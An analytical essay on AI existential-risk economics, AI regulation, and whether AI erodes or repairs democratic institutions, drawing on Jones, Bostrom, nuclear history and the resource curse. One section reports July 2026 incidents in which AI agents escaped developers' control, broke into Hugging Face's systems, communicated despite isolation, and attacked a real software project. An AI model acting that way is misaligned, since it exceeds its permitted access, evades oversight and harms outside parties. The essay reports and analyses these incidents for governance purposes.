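In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks when people should stop using a dangerous AI that makes them richer. Suppose it raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so they should continue. If the risk were 2 percent, the cost would be 12 percent and they should stop at once.

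As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly, so even at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction they should eventually stop. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, becoming 57 percent richer and accepting a 4 percent chance of extinction. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also makes people live longer.

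These calculations raise a question of justice. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to take the gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A single decision to continue or stop would therefore impose some people's preferences on everyone else, and the model provides no basis for deciding whose preferences should count.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes spending to reduce the risk, which the first model does not. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Allowing for how poorly safety spending might work, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year is justified in most scenarios, and that the best amount is over 8 percent on average, even without counting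 future generations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the best amount was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or spending couldn't reduce it.

Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risks in 2020, while 1 percent of American output is now more than $310 billion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is much too low because it leaves out what people forgo when regulators ban something, but the true figure would have to be thousands of times higher to match 1 percent of American output. Jones blames competition between laboratories. Each laboratory continues because it reasons that slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others, and that it may be safer than they are. The public's willingness to pay for safety does little good unless some institution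 can use it to restrain every laboratory.

### Nuclear weapons before and after treaties

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test, since the power to destroy came well before any agreement on controlling it. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries did not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963, and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Even then, the number of warheads kept growing, reaching about 70,000 in 1986.

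People suffered harm in the meantime. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million because they had misjudged one form of lithium, and the fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

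Treaties reduced the danger without ending it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Scholars still disagree about how much luck the world needed to avoid nuclear war. If the risk of one had been 1 percent a year since 1949, the chance of avoiding it until now would have been about 46 percent, so our survival is compatible with a serious risk. At 5 percent a year, the chance would have been only about 2 percent, which makes a risk that high unlikely.

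The case supports part of the argument about catastrophe. Capability did outrun governance, and the world survived long enough for governance to improve somewhat, though only narrowly. The Soviet Union was still a dictatorship when it signed these treaties, and neither it nor its rival had to become fairer. The Soviet Union needed enough competence and self-interest to keep an agreement, and its rival needed ways to check that it did.

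AI also looks harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, but anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. Gilson quotes Jones's worry about a world where eight billion people have access to "the red button".

### The agent incidents of July 2026

AI has not caused a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, but in July 2026 AI agents escaped their developers' control and affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that many more had communicated although they were supposed to be isolated. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model with its cyber safeguards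 off attacked a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no harm resulted.

These incidents are good evidence that capability can grow faster than safeguards, even in organisations that employ many safety researchers. They are weaker evidence of coming catastrophe, because people discovered them, investigated them and published much of what they found. An industry can learn from failures like these, as aviation has, if the early ones are small enough to survive.

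### Which rules bind AI developers

Governments have moved faster on AI than they did on nuclear weapons, though most of the new rules require developers to disclose what they do rather than meet a particular standard of safety. The position in early December 2026 was:

| Measure | Legally binding | Main requirements or powers | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
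| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yearly independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Companies' deadline is the end of December 2026 |

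The European law has the strongest penalties. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or about ten minutes of the same company's revenue.

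Enforcement has barely begun. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers the tests in which the agents escaped. New York and Illinois can't yet enforce their laws, which haven't taken effect. Six companies signed the voluntary Accord with President Trump in September and have agreed to carry it out. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

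For now, older laws may matter as much as newer ones. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices to demand testimony from Anthropic's executives.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) doubts that any of this can work. Veitch argues that the law can't classify an autonomous agent's actions as legal or illegal, because the agent is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment. In Veitch's view, dictatorships are as helpless as democracies. This argument seems too strong where a company runs the agent, because a court can hold the company liable without treating the agent as a person. It is more convincing for agents that operate on decentralised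 networks with no identifiable owner.

Speed is a more general problem. Genewein and colleagues think AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single one, so legislators might have to start again several times. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), and its audits begin about 18 months later. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers will have about 30 times as much by then. The law may still be useful, since auditors can examine whatever models exist in 2028, but legislators can't know now whether it will be enough.

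### Safety without broad reform

Someone can take these dangers seriously and still deny that society needs broad reform, and the Cold War offers some support for this view. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had missiles that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could expect to win by striking first. Weapons designers had made war less tempting before diplomats limited the number of missiles. Bostrom recommends deliberately trying to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

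For AI, such protection could include models that refuse to help with weapons, better screening for new diseases, and repairing software flaws before attackers find them. But protection has to keep improving. Suppose new defences stop nine out of ten attacks, while the number of people able to attack doubles every year. After a little over three years, as many attacks succeed as before. Bostrom also warns that in some fields attackers might keep the advantage however far technology advances.

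Insurance could help too, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge careless laboratories more. It works well for ordinary losses but badly for catastrophes, and it can't compensate anyone after human extinction. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 percent yearly risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It has little financial reason to pay more than that for a safeguard, even one that would remove the whole risk. Nuclear power had a similar problem. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor in 1957, so Congress capped the industry's liability and added up to $500 million of public cover.

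The last point in the reply is that an unjust state can govern safety competently. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, donated huge quantities of vaccine, and worked with the United States and many other countries to eradicate the disease by 1980. A government like that could inspect AI laboratories or join a treaty without holding free elections.

But the Soviet Union also shows what such a state can hide. It joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and secretly kept making them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Safety therefore requires that people can report a failure and that someone with power will act on the report. It doesn't require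 a just society, because a state can let engineers report failures without giving everyone the same freedom, though its rulers will be most tempted to suppress reports when the failure is their own.

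## Whether AI weakens or repairs institutions

An engineer who reports a dangerous failure needs a regulator, court or newspaper that will act on the report. AI may change how well these institutions work, so capability and institutional progress might not stay decoupled. If more capable AI gradually damages courts and parliaments, laboratories could eventually lose conditions they rely on. If AI improves institutions, gains in capability might lead to better government without anyone having to secure it first.

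### Machines that replace thinking

The 2020 pandemic divided workers into those who could work from home over the internet and those who had to work in person. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) calls the first group networkers and the second caretakers. Networkers receive digital information, apply what they know to it and send out new information. Myerson thinks AI could in principle learn any such job, given enough examples of how experts do it.

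With earlier machines, large organisations needed many more people who could read, write and make decisions, because motors replaced muscle while the telegraph and telephone gave people more information to think about. Myerson suggests that this growing literate middle class may have helped democracy spread in the twentieth century. If AI replaces these networkers, he expects fewer people to direct larger organisations and more people to go back to looking after local matters. He also expects people to invest less in their own education if employers pay less for intelligence, so he proposes taxing AI to subsidise schooling.

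A link between literacy and democracy is plausible, but an educated population can live under autocracy for a long time. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) that most countries had a majority of children in primary school before they became democracies. That order fits Myerson's account, but Paglayan argues that rulers built many of these schools to teach obedience.

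AI may also concentrate power within organisations whose staff keep their jobs. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because they can't collect what people on the spot know. A bank with 200 branches has the same problem, so it lets each branch manager approve loans to local firms. If an AI system at head office can read every customer's accounts and messages, the bank has less reason to leave the decision to the managers. They may stay on to deal with customers, but a shopkeeper who wants to contest a refusal would no longer have anyone nearby with the power to reverse it.

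### What oil did to states

Some writers on AI go further than Myerson and compare a state that depends on AI income with one that depends on oil. They call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists and political scientists have studied in countries rich in minerals. They argue that people would lose bargaining power. A government that depends on its people's work has a selfish reason to educate them, protect their property and listen to them, and that reason weakens if AI does the work.

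In this example with invented numbers, a ruler must either grant courts and elections, giving up privileges worth 40 a year, or face a general strike that stops half of all work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxing workers | 90 | 60 |
| Revenue from AI | 10 | 240 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue lost in the strike | 45 | 30 |
| Cost of granting courts and elections | 40 | 40 |
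| A selfish ruler's choice | Grant them | Refuse |

After AI, the state is three times as rich and could afford the reforms much more easily, but a selfish ruler no longer has enough reason to make them. In this case, growth in capability has weakened institutions without anyone planning it.

The evidence from oil partly supports this. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that developing countries with a lot of oil were 50 percent more likely to have autocratic governments than those without. Kevin Tsui (2011) studied oil discoveries, which depend less on politics than production does. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend three decades later.

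Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the resource curse in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for growing reliance on oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears after the 1970s, when governments nationalised oil industries that foreign companies had owned. Before then, much of the profit had gone abroad, so dictators couldn't use it to pay for police.

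If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI income depends on who receives it. Private companies now own most of the computing power. A government that has to tax them still depends on others for revenue, though on a few firms rather than millions of workers. That could make the firms' owners powerful without strengthening the head of state.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when drillers found a large oil field in 1969, and it taxed the oil companies heavily and saved much of the money. Its experience suggests that a country can escape the curse if it has good institutions before the money arrives. Similarly, Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006) found that natural resources were associated with slower growth in countries with weak institutions, but not in those with strong ones.

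But Norway faced an easier problem than AI could pose, because oil added to its income without replacing its workers. Most Norwegians went on working, paying taxes and joining unions, which gave them leverage that helped to keep their institutions honest. AI that replaced them would remove that leverage. No democracy has reached that point with AI. Personal income tax and social security contributions, which come mostly from wages, still bring in about half of tax revenue in rich countries.

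### Losing influence gradually

People could lose power even if nobody tries to take it from them. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a series of small improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People influence these systems explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on their work. A ministry, for example, can do only what its clerks are willing and able to do.

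Each step towards disempowerment can look sensible. Suppose each official at a benefits office decides 20 claims in an eight-hour day, spending 24 minutes on each. AI then drafts the decisions, and the office handles ten times as many claims with the same staff. The officials can still approve every decision, but they now have only 2.4 minutes for each claim. If the office kept to 24 minutes, it would need ten times the staff or leave most claimants waiting. After a few years, the officials are still formally in charge, but they barely understand the decisions they approve.

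Kulveit and colleagues think such changes across many institutions could add up to an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden takeover by AI. Citizens will have AI too, which could help them where somebody has to answer their appeals. For example, an agent working for a claimant could find the error in her refusal and write the appeal. But citizens who know exactly how a government has cheated them still need some means of making it stop, such as a vote or a strike.

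Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that people who rely on AI lose expertise, deliberate too little over important decisions and have less to do with one another. They call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the press. By an institution they mean the shared norms of a field, such as medicine, rather than a particular hospital. People maintain those norms by learning from colleagues, arguing with them and answering for mistakes. Hartzog and Silbey therefore expect AI to do harm even when people use it as its designers intended.

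The claim about expertise has some support. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. A change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. The comparison also doesn't show how well the same doctors did with AI, which matters at least as much to patients.

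According to Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied to Hartzog and Silbey by asking what they are comparing AI with. He suspects they are comparing it with institutions as they ought to work. Actual institutions can fall far short of that. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got no help or too little help with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. A fairly reliable chatbot may improve access to the law for a tenant who would otherwise face eviction alone, even if it would be a poor replacement for a good lawyer.

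The reply weakens the claim that AI must destroy institutions, but not the warning about expertise. Courts could serve more tenants this year, and there could still be fewer experienced lawyers in twenty years if law firms stop training beginners.

### Growth and democracy

Others expect technology to improve institutions, as it often has before. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that social change tends towards moral improvement, though nothing guarantees it. The material causes he lists are new sources of energy, larger groups and new technology. Technology can contribute whether or not its inventors intend it to. Washing machines and other appliances, for example, freed many women from housework and so helped them enter paid work and politics. Better farming reduced the need for land, which weakened one motive for war.

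Sauer also gives the strongest counterexample. Farming fed more people but made them easier to tax, because officials could count and seize grain. It helped create states that forced much of their population into servitude, and he thinks people in some places have only recently regained the leisure and well-being of hunter-gatherers. If technology takes thousands of years to improve institutions, people alive today can't count on benefiting.

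Modernisation theory is a more specific version of the hopeful view. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed in 1959 that richer countries were more often democratic, and many scholars concluded that growth brings democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi tested this in *Modernization* (1997) with data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. They found that growth did little to end dictatorships, but that democracies were more likely to survive in rich countries, and that none had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

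Carles Boix and Susan Stokes (2003) extended the data back to the nineteenth century and found that growth also helped create democracies. Acemoglu and three co-authors then showed in *Income and Democracy* (2008) that the relation disappears when researchers compare each country with its own past. Countries that grew faster did not become more democratic than others. Something in some countries' earlier history may have made them both rich and democratic.

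Recent cases also fit the theory poorly. China has grown much richer without holding free national elections. In 2020 V-Dem stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although it was much richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

Even if growth has usually helped democracy, growth from AI might not. Sauer quotes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that development helps democracy because people take up more specialised jobs, get more schooling and begin to bargain with those above them rather than obey. These changes give people leverage as well as money. AI could raise incomes while making specialised workers easier to replace, which would leave out the part of modernisation that Inglehart thinks matters. In that case, oil states would be a better guide than South Korea to the political effects of AI-driven growth.

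### Trials in deliberation and public administration

Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* argues that AI could help governments work better and representatives follow voters' wishes more closely, if people shape it well. Researchers and governments have begun to test parts of this idea.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on deliberation. It used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

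The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. But the mediators were other participants whom the researchers paid to write popular statements, not professionals. The groups also had no power to decide anything, and government ministers can ignore a consensus they dislike, however well AI has drafted it.

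The town of Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried a similar approach in early 2025 to plan for the next 25 years. Almost 8,000 area residents suggested ideas online or voted on other people's, casting more than a million votes. AI helped sort and summarise the results. More than 2,000 ideas won support from at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. The project shows that AI can help a town listen to far more people than a town meeting could hold. But it had no comparison group, people chose whether to take part, and the ideas that nearly everyone liked may not have involved hard choices.

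The results in public administration are mixed. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant for three months. They estimated it saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade, which evaluated its own use of the assistant over the same months, found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. Both trials are old by the standards of AI and tested an office assistant rather than an agent that can handle a whole case.

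AI can also speed up an institution's decisions without making them fairer. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose childcare benefit claims for closer checks, with nationality as one factor. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, and many fell into debt. Some of the harm came from the law, which let officials demand the whole benefit back for a small mistake. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021. The Netherlands scores near the top of most governance indices. Its institutions did not prevent the harm, but they helped people discover it and seek compensation.

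Judges may ignore a tool that researchers expect to help. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a statistical estimate of each defendant's risk before deciding on bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges released only slightly more people than before and gradually returned to their old habits.

Language models may be more consistent than judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The judges had been more lenient to a sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to precedent. They report that GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy for the defendant. Whether this is an improvement depends on what a court is for. A party who wants equal treatment may prefer the model, but one whose case shows that a precedent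 is unjust needs a judge who will recognize the injustice.

### Amodei on whether AI favours democracy

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. People use AI against each other in politics and war, so it can help either side. He adds that autocrats particularly need propaganda and surveillance.

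He thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere, but only if democracies control the most powerful systems. They could then counter propaganda and provide information that autocrats couldn't block. Within democracies, he suggests that AI could help judges notice their own bias, citizens find compromises and everyone claim the public services they are legally entitled to. He calls these ideas somewhat vague and is much less confident about them than about medicine.

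Amodei is more pessimistic in his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice as uses of AI that tend to favour autocracies. He notes that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. An autonomous drone would have carried out the order unless someone had designed it to refuse. Amodei also shares the worry behind the intelligence curse, since he thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole.

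Amodei's remedies include denying advanced chips to China, arming democracies with AI, and banning its use for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He has a commercial interest in some of this advice, since his company sells AI to democratic governments and competes with Chinese laboratories, though he does include democracies and AI companies among those who might abuse AI. His remedies are also partly circular, because they rely on democratic institutions to restrain the governments that use these tools, and he thinks some of those safeguards are already eroding.

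AI's clearest effect seems to be making surveillance cheaper. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informants, or one for every 60 inhabitants. In *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, Etzioni reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that the expense of such surveillance long held dictatorships back and that AI removes it. This fits the evidence from China, where police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest.

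Etzioni asks whether power over AI or access to it is growing faster. The available figures are mixed. Nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people now use AI, and anyone with suitable computers can run open models that are only months behind the best. But two countries have most of the computing power, and companies own most of that. A dissident can use a good model to write better leaflets, but she can't match a state that can run a million copies of it to read everyone's messages.

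### Wider differences between countries

Nagar and Eaves reject the assumption that AI will push all institutions the same way. They regard it as a "critical juncture", a shock that turns small differences between institutions into large ones, as Acemoglu and Robinson think the Black Death did. They give four reasons to expect this from AI:

- It affects many sectors, and each in its own way.
- It changes much faster than the law, so the rules a country already has determine its first response.
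- Access to chips, energy and the internet is very unequal.
- Governments disagree about what AI is.

The last and most original reason is that governments see AI differently. In 2020 hardly any government doubted that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. But the United Arab Emirates saw AI as a chance to industrialise and appointed a minister for it, while Britain worried about severe harm and set up an institute to test models. Nagar and Eaves expect governments to diverge most if capability grows quickly and stays in a few countries. If it grows slowly and spreads widely, governments will have time to copy what works elsewhere.

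However, their examples mostly show institutions becoming different, not better or worse. Serfdom was plainly worse than freedom, but a country with an AI minister isn't obviously better or worse governed than one with a testing institute. Their argument also allows for good policy in poor countries. They cite India's public systems for digital identity and payments, which brought millions of people without bank accounts into the financial system without copying the American or Chinese model.

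### Which account the evidence favours

The worldwide indices can't show whether AI weakens or repairs institutions, because democracy began declining before language models could have contributed, and nobody has separated AI's effect from those of wars, inflation or social media. The argument from lost leverage hasn't really been tested either, because most people still have jobs and pay taxes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very serious outcome, and also considers unprecedented freedom possible.

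The evidence so far best fits the view that AI helps an institution's leaders do what they already want to do. Chinese police used it to control unrest, and Bowling Green used it to consult residents. The evidence is stronger for control than for repair, because police across China have bought surveillance systems for years, with a measurable effect on protest, while most of the promising results on repair come from pilots and experiments that had no political power. So far, AI has probably done more to entrench capable autocracies than to improve democracies.

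The three accounts can also be partly true at once. Let Q be a country's institutional quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and U its use of AI on the same scale. A simple model is:

yearly change in Q due to AI = a × U + b × U × (Q − 0.5)

Here a is AI's effect on a country with middling institutions, negative if AI erodes them and positive if it repairs them. If b is positive, well-governed countries do better than badly governed ones, as the divergence argument predicts. Suppose that a is −0.02, b is 0.1 and two countries both use AI fully. A country whose institutions score 0.8 gains 0.01 a year, while one at 0.4 loses 0.03. Institutions improve only in countries that score above 0.7. Separate studies of these two countries would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI repairs institutions or destroys them.

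Estimating a and b would require data from many countries over many years, and well-governed countries may adopt AI earlier, which would confuse cause and effect. Narrower measurements could test each mechanism sooner:

| Claim | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI income frees rulers from their people | Share of state revenue from wages, school spending, civil rights | Wage taxes shrink, but schooling and rights hold up for a decade |
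| AI erodes expertise | How well staff work without AI after a year of using it | Their skills don't decline |
| AI repairs public services | Wrong refusals, waiting times and successful appeals | Offices with AI do no better than similar offices without it |
| AI widens differences | The same service measures in well and badly governed countries | Both groups change by similar amounts |

Measuring political influence is harder but possible. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 American policy proposals with opinion polls from 1981 to 2002. After accounting for the wishes of the affluent and of interest groups, they found that average citizens' preferences had little effect on the outcome. Critics reply that the middle class and the rich wanted the same thing on most issues. Repeating such a study every few years would show whether ordinary people's influence falls as AI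 takes over more work and would give Perlman the baseline he asks for.

Public services offer the quickest test. A government that plans to introduce AI in 200 benefits offices over two years could draw lots to decide which offices go first. By the end of the first year, 100 offices would have AI and 100 would not, and the government could compare how many eligible people each group had refused.
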